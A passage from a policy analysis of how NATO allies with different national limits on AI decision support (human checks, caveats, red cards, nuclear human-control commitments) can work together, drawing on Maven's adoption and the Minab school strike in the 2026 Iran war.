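| Six principles | In force since 2021 | NATO bodies and member states, as a political commitment | Each state checks its own systems, or uses NATO procedures |
| Risk or impact assessment before deployment | In the 2021 strategy | NATO, for the AI it deploys | NATO itself |
| Certification standard | Begun in 2023, with no apparent announcement of completion | NATO bodies, once NATO issues it | NATO bodies themselves |
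| Periodic reviews against the principles | In the review board's mandate | Leaders of NATO's own AI projects | The same project leaders |
| Alliance-wide testing | A goal in the 2024 strategy | Nobody yet | Test centres, if allies use them |

The stricter duties therefore fall on NATO's headquarters and agencies, while most of the analysts and officials who might use AI in a crisis work for member states. Even inside NATO, the people who run a project assess whether it follows the principles. Their assessment is unlikely to reassure an ally that already doubts the project, even when it is honest and useful.

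The 2024 strategy is also firmer about adoption than about safeguards. It calls for "measurable steps" to put AI into allied forces through NATO's defence planning process, in which members accept targets for what they will provide. It contains no similar mechanism for the principles. The review board's mandate requires it to avoid "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, and the White House used the same phrase in its memorandum of June 2026. Well before American policy changed, NATO wanted safeguards that would not slow adoption.

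NATO can run a compulsory check when it decides that one matters. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* reports that the alliance's Security Accreditation Board granted full accreditation to MSS NATO, its Maven system from Palantir. This check tests whether a system is secure enough to run, not whether its advice is sound. But a body other than the project's own team makes the decision, and the published arrangements for responsible use include no such outside decision.

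The same purchase also complicates the argument from trust. NATO bought its most prominent decision support system apparently without a finished certification standard. Allies may have trusted the supplier, the American experience with Maven or their own trials, or they may have wanted the software badly enough to buy it anyway. Whatever the reason, they do not seem to have required a shared certificate of responsible use before working together. Some members have turned similar principles into requirements at home, as Britain has with its compulsory performance targets. There is no public sign that NATO has done so for the whole alliance, and its strategies contain no common purchasing clause. The alliance can encourage companies to follow the principles, but that is much weaker than refusing to buy from companies that don't.

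### The wider declarations, and who signed them

Allies have also made commitments outside NATO. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By the end of 2024, more than fifty states had endorsed it, including most NATO members but not China or Russia. The declaration explicitly covers decision support. It asks states to test military AI for defined uses, have senior officials oversee the applications with the gravest consequences, and train users to reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states comply.

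Washington chose that February's summit in The Hague to launch the declaration. The summit was the first in a series on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit has produced its own text for states to endorse. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore school of security studies, compares the results:

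| Summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 by late February | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

REAIM's 2026 text, *Pathways to Action*, is the most useful of the three on AI decision support. It states that these systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, and that the right degree of human involvement depends partly on training and fatigue. It asks states to write testing requirements into their procurement, limit each system to the uses for which they have tested it, and keep audit trails. These measures would do much to make NATO's principles verifiable by a partner. But the text only invites states to adopt them, and lets each state decide how.

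By July 2026 the number of endorsements had risen to 45, according to the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's foreign ministry. Of NATO's 32 members, 24 had signed, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Turkey. The eight that had not signed were the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

Three-quarters of the alliance publicly endorsed safeguards for AI advice after the United States, its leading member, had declined to, which is some evidence against levelling down. Signing brought these states no obvious reward, so if fear of American displeasure governed everything they did, they could easily have declined too. But signing also required little of them, since they gave up no system and accepted no inspection.

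The pattern of absences is less encouraging. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that several people at the summit said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. Poland and the three Baltic states all border Russia or its ally Belarus and rely heavily on American protection. But a government can stay out of a declaration for many reasons, including a wish to keep its options open in a war it considers likely, so these facts may not be connected.

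The United States has also changed its position at the United Nations. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that it opposed a general resolution on military AI in November 2025, after voting for a similar one a year earlier. The resolution passed a General Assembly committee by 166 votes to 5, with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi also voting against. The American delegation objected that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. A government could hold that view and still want firm standards among allies. The objection does not explain the American absence at A Coruña as easily, because *Pathways to Action* would have created no regime and left every decision with the state concerned.

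### Human control over nuclear decisions

The most specific promise about AI advice comes from NATO's three nuclear powers, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2022 they submitted a joint paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In it, they promise to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons.

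The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to at least some of the steps by which a president or prime minister learns what is happening, such as judging whether a radar track is a missile. The same paper commits the three states to procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis. That commitment matters as much here as the better-known one on human control, because a human check most easily becomes a formality when time is short.

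The promise does not ban AI from nuclear warning or planning. A model could draft the assessment as long as people kept control of the critical steps, and each government decides which steps are critical. An ally without nuclear weapons therefore cannot tell whether a person checks the original data or only approves the model's summary. The objection about thresholds also applies here, although "all actions" is firmer than "appropriate levels".

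Later texts have mostly been narrower. The first version of the American-led Political Declaration repeated the nuclear promise almost word for word, but the version that states later endorsed left it out. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported that in May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to match the three allies' position. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If a machine drafted a false warning and a president believed it, that would not breach their understanding, though it might well breach the 2022 promise.

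In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and all three allies voted against. According to RSIS, they explained that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for these systems. They did not object to human control itself, so the vote did not retract their commitment to it, but it does show that they see a role for AI in nuclear command and want to keep that option open. The three also acted together, as they had in 2022, so allies can coordinate to resist a common rule as well as to make one.

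The European Union still treated the promise as current in its statement of 30 April 2026 to the treaty's next review conference. The EU (2026) welcomed the three-power commitment, quoted its wording on informing decisions, and called on Russia and other nuclear-armed states to follow. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that proposals for human control at first had unusually broad support at the conference. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go*, the second revised draft of the final document called for full human control at all times, but the third replaced this with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of new technologies. The conference ended without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) attributes that failure to disputes over Iran, so it is weak evidence of governments' views on AI. The third draft is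 better evidence, because negotiators had dropped the call for full human control before the conference failed.

The Trump administration does not appear to have publicly confirmed or withdrawn the 2022 promise. The promise is probably still the three governments' joint position, but because an earlier president made it in a conference paper, it gives allies little assurance about current American practice. The Senate's draft defence bill would put only part of the promise into law, since the bill's ban on AI in launch decisions does not appear to cover the advice that precedes them.

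In most crises the promise would also apply late, if at all. A warning of troops near a border first informs decisions about conventional forces, which the 2022 paper does not cover. If the crisis worsened, leaders might use the same warning when considering their nuclear options. By then the model's draft could have passed through several allied headquarters, and other reports might already treat its judgement as fact.

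## The case that allies can work together under different rules

Allies have fought side by side for decades without agreeing on which weapons are lawful, whom they may detain or what counts as a military target. This record suggests that they may not need common limits on AI advice either. Each ally could set its own limits or have none, and staff at their shared headquarters would have to know the differences and plan around them. If common limits are unnecessary, NATO's slow progress on a certification standard would matter much less. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warned that AI might worsen the old difficulties of multinational operations, but proposed that leaders learn from past cases of successful cooperation.

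### The legal gaps allies already manage

Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, describes the widest of these gaps in Articles of War's *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (2024). The United States has not joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which contains most of the treaty rules on how states may fight one another. Turkey is the only other NATO member outside it. The United States accepts many of the protocol's provisions as customary law, which binds every state, but it often interprets them more loosely than its allies do. All of them agree that a tank factory is a lawful target, for example, but the United States also targets things that merely sustain an enemy's war effort, such as the oil trade that financed Islamic State. Most allies think such things are too remotely linked to the fighting to be lawful targets.

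Detention is a stronger example. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled that people detained in an armed conflict are entitled to safeguards such as judicial review. The United States takes a narrower view, so some partners have had to hold prisoners in their own facilities, with their own guards, instead of handing them to American forces. These partners kept their limit while working with a more permissive ally.

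Schmitt considers such differences more manageable than they first appear, but he adds that they often require "a complex division of labor or creative legal interpretation of national positions". A division of labour leaves an ally's rule unchanged, but creative interpretation may weaken it. If a government stretched a rule until its forces could join an operation, that would be levelling down, even though the government could truthfully say that its law had not changed.

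Governments also have legal reasons to resist levelling down. Goddard (2017), in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, explains that international law judges each state's conduct against that state's own obligations, so a joint attack can be lawful for one participant and unlawful for another. A state usually remains responsible for its troops even when they serve under a foreign commander. In *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held the Netherlands responsible for the conduct of Dutch soldiers in Iraq under the operational control of a British headquarters. The levelling-down argument tends to leave out the possibility that a government that adopts a partner's looser practice may still have to defend it before its own judges.

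Goddard, a barrister in the Royal Navy, finds no general rule against fighting alongside a state with different legal standards, although a state can be responsible for knowingly helping another to break the law. He also shows that allies' differences go beyond the treaties they have signed. Two states may have the same obligation and interpret it differently, or agree on the interpretation and disagree about the facts. They may also differ in how willing they are to risk a court later ruling against them.

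Limits on AI advice could vary in all these ways. NATO's principles leave room for different interpretations, and two allies that agree an analyst must read the sources might still disagree about whether a tired analyst with forty reports to clear had really read them. A common NATO text would settle only some of these differences, so allies will need ways to work under different rules even if they adopt one.

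In Goddard's account, a coalition can adopt its most restrictive member's position on every point, or let each member follow its own rules. Most coalitions choose something in between. Common rules become more useful, and separate rules less suitable, as forces become more closely integrated. This is a problem for the view that allies can work together under different rules, because a shared AI system integrates their staff work very closely.

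### How a red card works

Suppose NATO is at war and its planners want to destroy an enemy fuel depot on the edge of a town. The steps below combine Goddard's account of the red card with NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*. The depot and the two allies are invented.

1. Before the operation, the North Atlantic Council approves the kinds of target that commanders may attack and the level of civilian harm they may accept. The restrictive ally sets a lower level for its own forces.
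2. Intelligence staff identify and locate the depot, and assess how reliable their sources are. A board with legal advisers confirms that it is a valid target.
3. Planners choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and propose using the restrictive ally's aircraft.
4. The commander considers the attack. Usually in parallel, the restrictive ally's representative considers whether its aircraft may take part. The representative has national legal advisers and needs to see the imagery and other intelligence.
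5. The estimate exceeds the level that the representative may approve, so he or she refers the target to the capital. The government refuses, and the representative plays the red card.
6. The restrictive ally's aircraft stay on the ground, and the commander changes the plan.

The depot stays on the target list after the refusal. The commander could give the task to an ally with a higher limit, ask the planners for a smaller weapon that would bring the estimate within the restrictive ally's limit, attack the road to the depot instead, or leave the target alone. If no other ally has suitable aircraft, or if the attack has to start from the restrictive ally's territory, one red card may stop the attack.

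The procedure already includes something close to a shared decision support tool. NATO has no method of its own for estimating civilian harm and normally uses the American one, but each ally can still apply its own limit to the result. However, if the method underestimates the harm, an ally with a stricter limit will apply that limit to an estimate that is too low.

### When the restricted thing is advice

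A state can refuse to send its aircraft at any point before take-off. AI-generated advice is harder to refuse, because an assessment may reach every ally in the headquarters at once and officers cannot unread it. If one ally forbids its analysts to use the model, the commander can assign the analysis to another ally, just as with the attack on the depot. But while the restrictive ally can stay out of a reassigned attack, its staff may still receive a reassigned assessment as a finished report.

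The representative also needs good intelligence to make an informed decision about using the red card, and software may have chosen the images and drafted the summary. The decision might then rest on material that the restrictive ally's own analysts could not lawfully have produced. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people find it hard to verify the output of such systems independently under time pressure, and a representative would be under that pressure while an attack waits for approval.

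The law also gives governments a strong reason to control their own attacks, but only an indirect one to control the advice behind them. Goddard deals with conduct for which a state may be legally responsible and mostly leaves policy aside, but many limits on AI advice, including Britain's directive, are policy. A court is unlikely to ask whether an analyst used a language model unless someone was killed or detained as a result.

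A restrictive ally could avoid much of this by applying its limit to what its own forces do. It could declare that they will not act on an AI-generated assessment until one of its own analysts has checked the sources. The headquarters could treat this as an ordinary caveat, and the red-card holder could enforce it by asking for a record of the check. The ally would need labels showing which assessments involved AI, but its partners would not have to change their own rules.

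The allies would also have to agree on what the caveat covers. They would need to decide, for example, whether a machine-translated intercept counts as AI-generated, and whether a report does if an analyst wrote it alone from a list of documents that software had ranked. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* asks whether existing coalition practices suit a setting where one nation's analysts receive output from another nation's AI. The article recommends that the Pentagon work with partners on a common technical glossary and test AI in conditions that resemble coalition use. Without a common glossary, two allies could accept the same caveat and follow it differently.

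Even a well-drafted caveat of this kind would mainly protect decisions to use force. It would not cover what a minister comes to believe about the enemy's intentions. It also would not cover options that software ranks too low for staff to consider, because a representative can play a red card only against an option that someone has proposed.

### Whose threshold should govern

To settle the question of authority that NATO has left open, Oktenli proposes that a shared autonomous system follow the most restrictive threshold that any participating state has declared and log which threshold it applied. Allies would rehearse their disagreements in exercises. This is one independent researcher's proposal, and there is no public sign that NATO has adopted it.

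One concern is that a strike under one member's permissive rules could commit the whole coalition to consequences that its more cautious members never authorised. Allies have not decided in advance whether responsibility would lie with the state that fired, the state whose sensors supplied the data, or the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold.

Oktenli writes about autonomous strikes that happen too fast for a person to review, but several of his ideas would suit decision support. Before sharing a system, allies could declare their limits on advice, such as a requirement that every warning of attack have a second source. A log could record which check each warning received and who carried it out. Exercises could include a warning that staff may use under one ally's rules but not under another's. His concern about commitment also applies, since an unchecked warning could lead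 the alliance to mobilise.

The strict default is harder to transfer from strikes to advice. In a strike, it normally means waiting for a person to authorise the attack. With advice, it means someone must check every item, including those the restrictive ally will never use. Checking can delay warnings, and a late warning can do as much harm as a false one. Oktenli also argues that machine speed displaces the commander's own decision. A decision support system leaves that decision to the commander, so allies can apply the stricter rule more selectively.

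In a hypothetical example, a shared system produces 200 AI-generated items an hour, such as summaries, warnings and marked images, and one analyst can check 20 an hour. The restrictive ally requires a human check, but the lead state does not. Thirty of the 200 items (15%) involve the restrictive ally, because its staff will use them or its forces may act on them.

| Rule | Checks an hour | Analysts needed | What it protects | What it loses |
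|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strictest rule governs everything | 200 | 10 | All allies, even when an item travels further than expected | Time and staff, and permissive allies' freedom to use their own rule |
| The strictest rule governs items touching the restrictive ally | 30 | 2 (1.5 rounded up) | The restrictive ally's own forces and decisions | Checks on the other 170 items |
| The lead state's rule governs | Possibly 0 | Possibly none | Speed and a single simple procedure | The restrictive ally's safeguard, unless it makes its own checks elsewhere |

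These figures are for analysts on duty at one time. To cover a full day in eight-hour shifts, the headquarters would need 30 analysts under the strictest rule and six under the selective one. The ten analysts on each shift under the strictest rule would have no spare capacity, so a single busy hour would create a backlog. The two on each shift under the selective rule could handle 40 items, a fifth of the total.

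The selective rule is much cheaper and is the closest of the three to how caveats work now. It also has a political advantage because the restrictive ally could supply both analysts itself, so its partners would not pay for a safeguard they did not choose. They might still have to wait for the result.

Its weakness is that someone has to sort the items before anyone checks them. If the sorting missed one in ten of the 30, three unchecked items an hour would reach the restrictive ally, or 72 a day. An item may also seem irrelevant at first. A note about fuel deliveries might concern only the lead state's planners in the morning but appear in a paper for the restrictive ally's minister by evening.

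Combining items makes the sorting harder. Suppose staff build each report from five items, use each item once and mix the subjects at random. The chance that a report contains at least one item touching the restrictive ally is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. If that ally's rule requires analysts to check every item in such a report, they must check about 111 items an hour, and the headquarters needs six analysts instead of two. Real staff would group items by subject, which would lower the number of analysts needed, but a language model that condenses everything into one daily briefing would raise it back towards ten.

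### Spreadsheets, and what software could do with them

The selective rule depends on staff knowing each ally's limits. Goddard reports that coalitions often draw up a matrix of each state's position on problems that may arise. In *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 study from the American research centre CSET, Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn report that coalitions have tracked national caveats in "enormous spreadsheets". An officer with little time therefore has to find the right entry and hope that it is up to date.

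The study examines four uses of AI decision support in coalitions: building a shared picture of the operation, supporting targeting decisions, releasing information to foreign partners faster, and translating. CSET sees advantages in each and concludes that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. Governments restrict what they share, and allies may distrust one another or the technology. Some also face a domestic backlash over contracts with American suppliers. This partly supports the tolerant view, since it suggests that technology can ease many of the practical difficulties of working together. But the political obstacles include the differences that allies would have to manage to work together.

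Software already helps apply disclosure rules, which determine who may see a piece of information. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists "machine-assisted disclosure" among the basic capabilities that Palantir describes for Maven, and CSET considers such systems useful for managing complicated disclosure guidance. Applying caveats automatically is a related but different task, because caveats determine what a state's forces may do. CSET's executive summary does not claim that software can do this, and there seems to be no public example of a coalition that relies on software for it.

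Some caveats would be easy to automate. Software can check whether a flight crosses a line on a map, or whether a warning cites two sources. It would have difficulty determining whether those sources are independent, and it has nothing definite to test when a rule requires "appropriate" human judgement. Goddard also cautions that formal caveats may not reveal every difference between allies. Software cannot apply a limit that a state has never declared. It would be safer to have the software flag a possible conflict and leave the decision to the ally's representative.

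A machine-readable list of limits would also be valuable to an enemy. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* argues that visible differences between allies' rules give adversaries "a map of where the alliance hesitates". The article concerns autonomous systems, but the danger may be greater for AI advice, because an enemy who knew which ally's reports went unchecked would know where to plant false information. A list kept in a spreadsheet would carry the same risk, so this is mainly a reason to protect the list and keep some of its details out of public declarations.

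### Whether different rules can survive a faster headquarters

Goddard describes the commander and the red-card holders as usually considering a target in parallel, which explains why national checks have often added less delay than one might expect. A 30-minute national review adds no delay if the commander takes two hours to decide. But if AI helps the commander decide in five minutes, the same review adds 25 minutes, and the restrictive ally slows the decision even though its own process hasn't changed.

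American forces are already adopting AI decision support. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that advanced AI tools can turn processes that once took hours or even days into seconds, but insisted that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, with AI helping to plan the operations.

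A red-card holder might keep up better than one would expect from the total number of attacks, because it would review only those that might involve its own forces. If a coalition matched the 1,000 attacks that American forces reportedly made on the first day of that war, and 15% of them might involve the restrictive ally's forces, its representatives would have 150 to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 25 hours of work, or four officers on eight-hour shifts. Most governments could provide that many officers. But attacks can't be scheduled evenly, and a target referred to the capital could take far longer than ten minutes to review.

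Allies already deal with urgent targets by making some decisions in advance. Under NATO's doctrine, commanders can use pre-approved categories of target and a table showing who may authorise an attack and how much civilian harm they may accept. An ally with restrictive rules could treat AI advice in a similar way. It might approve a tested model's supply reports in advance, without checking each one, but still require an analyst to review every warning of attack. This would save time, but the government would be accepting a whole class of outputs before seeing any of them.

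Advance approval is least useful when the system produces a kind of warning it has never produced before, which is also when the ally with stricter rules most needs time to check. Allies can work under different rules in a headquarters that makes decisions quickly only if its commander is prepared to wait in such cases. An ally could ask for that assurance before it contributes forces, when it has more leverage than it will have during a crisis.

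### Work that goes to someone else

Those who support letting allies keep different rules have to accept that restrictive allies will sometimes lose work. Goddard argues that commanders need to understand the differences between allies so that they can assign forces well. Giving a task to an ally that can lawfully do it is part of the system and need not be a punishment for the ally that cannot. The detention example shows that a restrictive ally can also keep its rule and take on a different share of the work.

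The arrangement is less healthy if the restrictive ally does not know what it has lost. A commander who expects the ally's checks to be slow may quietly stop sending urgent assessments to the ally's analysts. Since no one has refused anything or asked the ally to change its rules, its representative has nothing to report to the capital.

Software could keep a commander from noticing that one ally has dropped out of the most important work. CSIS describes how a Maven user can select an asset, such as an aircraft, and then order a strike with it. If a system like this held every ally's caveats, it could leave the restrictive ally's aircraft out of its suggestions. Software could also pass over that ally's analysts if it assigned each report to whoever was likely to finish it soonest.

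Documented cases of a headquarters quietly bypassing an ally because of the ally's limits on AI are hard to find. That is weak evidence either way, since headquarters rarely publish how they divide their work. Oktenli's log would help if it also recorded who received each task. Suppose the restrictive ally supplies 15% of the analysts but receives only 3% of the urgent assessments. Language skills or security clearances might explain the difference, so the ally would need to compare its share of urgent assessments before and after it adopted the limit. A headquarters is unlikely to collect those figures unprompted, so a restrictive ally would do well to ask for them when it joins.

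## The case for loosening national limits for the alliance's sake

When a commander routes urgent work around a restrictive ally, another contingent has to do it. Those who want looser national limits argue that the restrictive ally is imposing this extra work on partners who had no say in the matter. They see a limit on AI advice much as they would see a neglected air defence system. Proponents of the levelling-down view predict a drift towards permissive practice and regret it. Those who want looser limits think allies should move that way deliberately, because a slow or poorly equipped member puts the others at risk.

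### Speed in an alliance of 32

American officers often explain the value of speed with the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting described by Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force. The side that finishes the cycle first acts on current information, while its opponent responds to a situation that has already changed. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, said in a report carried by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must get through the loop.

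American leaders say AI already benefits their forces. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, crediting AI tools with "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth told a Senate hearing that the United States has to "stay ahead" and named targeting cycles among the things AI improves. Both men were defending American practice, and neither was asking anything of allies.

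The argument is stronger for an alliance that decides by consensus, because it can decide only as fast as its slowest member. If 31 members can decide within six hours and one needs thirty, NATO needs thirty. But if that member needs thirty hours because its government has to wait for a vote in parliament, dropping a ninety-minute check that its analysts finish in the meantime would not help NATO decide sooner.

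Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, argued in Washington in February that deterring Russia depends partly on proof that allies can bring new technology to the fight as quickly as Moscow (Defense One, 2026). If Russia saw NATO lagging, it might make a "miscalculation" like the one in 2022, when it launched its wider war on Ukraine. By this reasoning, a national test that keeps software out of service for a year could weaken deterrence even if no crisis occurred that year.

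It is unclear how much any one limit matters to Moscow. Vandier's examples of Russian adaptation were satellite imagery, command and drones, and a rule that an analyst must read the original intercepts is minor by comparison. Hasty adoption is risky too, since a false warning that set allied troops moving could also lead Russia to miscalculate.

### What Vandier and David want changed

Vandier has complained about rules for years, though usually not rules on AI advice. He told Politico that Europe could not win a future arms race "with the rules they've imposed on themselves today", referring to the compliance burden on arms manufacturers (relayed in Vialko, *Europe must 'wake up' to win arms race*). When he said in March 2026 that "it's a question of speed", he meant weapons production (Arab News, *NATO commander says allies must urgently rethink defense*).

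His most relevant remarks came in November 2026. Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) reports that he blamed outdated security policies for hindering NATO's use of AI by limiting allies' ability to share classified information. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in showing NATO as divided. It also paraphrased an account in another publication, Rapporteur, so the wording may not be his. But the complaint matches what other NATO officials have said openly.

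One of them is Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine and NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence. In May he said that NATO's 32 members share commercial intelligence, such as satellite pictures bought from companies, through "exceptions and workarounds", according to Defense News (2026). He wanted new rules on data use, classification, contracts and who may receive what. He also warned that AI would complicate this work, especially because some members, including the United States, are already integrating it, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In Sputnik's version, he blamed differences in how members regulate AI. That would be the closest any of these NATO officials has come to criticising national limits themselves.

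Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, mostly criticises working habits. He told a conference in Brussels that NATO staff are "drowning with data" but "starving for wisdom and strategic insight", according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). He wants to connect the allies' data, because AI pointed at only one system cannot give staff the whole picture, and eventually to have a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain". In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (2026), he says that admirals and generals already understand the need for these tools, and that the obstacle is the "frozen middle", officers of about his own rank who would rather stick with PowerPoint. He calls their thinking dangerous but understandable.

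In these remarks, Vandier and David propose removing barriers to sharing information, not dropping human checks. The two changes can have opposite effects on safety. If allies loosen a sharing rule, an analyst may gain access to an intercept that she can use to test a summary of it, but if they loosen the requirement that she check the summary before anyone relies on it, she may never look at it. Sharing also carries risks, such as leaks or misuse by the recipient. David argues that NATO's version of Maven is now the alliance's most advanced means of controlling who sees what, which suggests that he wants to manage access to information rather than simply abolish restrictions.

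A government could accept everything Vandier and David have asked for here and keep all its human checks. The case for loosening those checks needs evidence that AI does the work well enough without them, or that the delay they cause does more harm than the mistakes they prevent would.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known statistic in favour of rapid adoption comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. With Maven, the corps needed 20 people in 2022 for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the figure to an analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They add that the corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Officers and software engineers developed the system together, and within two years it was central to the corps' targeting.

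A hundredfold saving is impressive even if the true figure is several times smaller. But it comes from comparing staff numbers nineteen years apart, not from a trial in which matched teams did the same work with and without AI. Sensors, networks and data storage also improved over those years, so the comparison cannot isolate AI's contribution. The corps' advance was in directing artillery and missiles. Air operations are more complicated and have a 72-hour planning cycle, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that AI could make a much faster cycle possible.

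A system that reduces team size can still make more mistakes than the people it replaces. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The data are old by AI standards, and today's system may do far better. They also cover only object recognition in images, which is one step in targeting.

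The comparison also leaves out the time that allies need to agree, since the corps answered to one government. But it does support keeping national checks, because they would use up little of the labour saved. If restrictive allies insisted on adding ten analysts to the team of 20 to check its sources, the resulting team of 30 would still be 98.5% smaller than one of 2,000, compared with 99% without the checkers. A headquarters that saves this much labour can easily spare staff for the checks, although it may not always have time to wait for them.

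American forces clearly find the software useful. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026. An ally that avoids such tools altogether will probably fall behind, but the case for loosening limits often fails to distinguish it from an ally that uses them and checks their output.

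### Lin-Greenberg's warning, six years on

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg based part of his warning on the time that governments with different interests need to bargain. He imagined AI detecting that a rival was about to move its missile launchers out of their garrisons. Allied leaders might disagree about how to respond but have little time to argue before the launchers dispersed, and even less if the rival also used AI to move faster.

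Both restrictive and permissive allies face this problem. Even if every member dropped its human checks, the governments would still disagree about whether to strike the launchers. Faster analysis might leave national politics as the only slow part of the process, and the pressure to speed up would then fall on consultation.

AI can also give allies more time to confer. If the launchers will leave at noon and analysts would have noticed the preparations at eleven, software that detects them at eight gives allies four hours instead of one. They could spend ninety minutes checking the evidence and still have longer to confer than before. This works for a slow build-up on a border, but less well for a mobile target that appears without notice and disappears within minutes.

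Lin-Greenberg also expected a divide between "AI haves" and "have-nots", and his precedent strengthens the case for loosening national limits. In NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, a small number of allies carried out most of the campaign because many members had few precision-guided weapons and often lacked the training to use them. States that cannot use AI may likewise leave more work to those that can. But the gap in 1999 came from equipment and training, and Lin-Greenberg observed that NATO's poorer members were spending on conventional forces and replacing Cold War hardware instead of on AI. Loosening national limits would do little for an army that has neither the software nor the people to run it.

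Experience since 2020 supports some of his predictions better than others. The divide he predicted is real. The International Centre for Defence and Security found in November 2026 that AI adoption was uneven across NATO's European members, although the alliance's purchase of a shared Maven system may narrow the gap. Vandier and Lynch still complain about the barriers to sharing data that he wanted allies to remove. His prediction about consultation is largely untested. The United States and Israel started the 2026 war with Iran, so it did not show whether NATO's members could agree fast enough to keep up with American targeting. It is hard to find a documented case of AI leaving NATO too little time to compromise.

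Advocates of looser limits also tend to overlook public opinion. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans, and he thought such opposition might lead a government to object to an ally using them on its territory. The survey was about weapons, and people may well object less to AI advice. But if a limit helps persuade a sceptical public to accept a joint operation, dropping it could harm the alliance more than the time saved would help it.

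### Error and civilian harm in the war with Iran

Supporters of AI advice also argue that better information should spare civilians. Large human staffs have made terrible mistakes, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. If software could have caught either mistake, a rule that kept it out of the headquarters would have led to avoidable deaths.

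The war with Iran is the largest public test of AI-assisted targeting by American forces so far. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed how to carry out the attack. According to Just Security, the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what American forces could have processed before Maven. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested targets itself, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest.

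American forces mistakenly hit the school, in the southern town of Minab, with two Tomahawk missiles on that first day, 28 February. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including those of at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so outsiders know of its findings only through officials who spoke to journalists.

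Those officials trace the problem of outdated data back several years. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures of the site showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays these details in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), along with Palantir's reply that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

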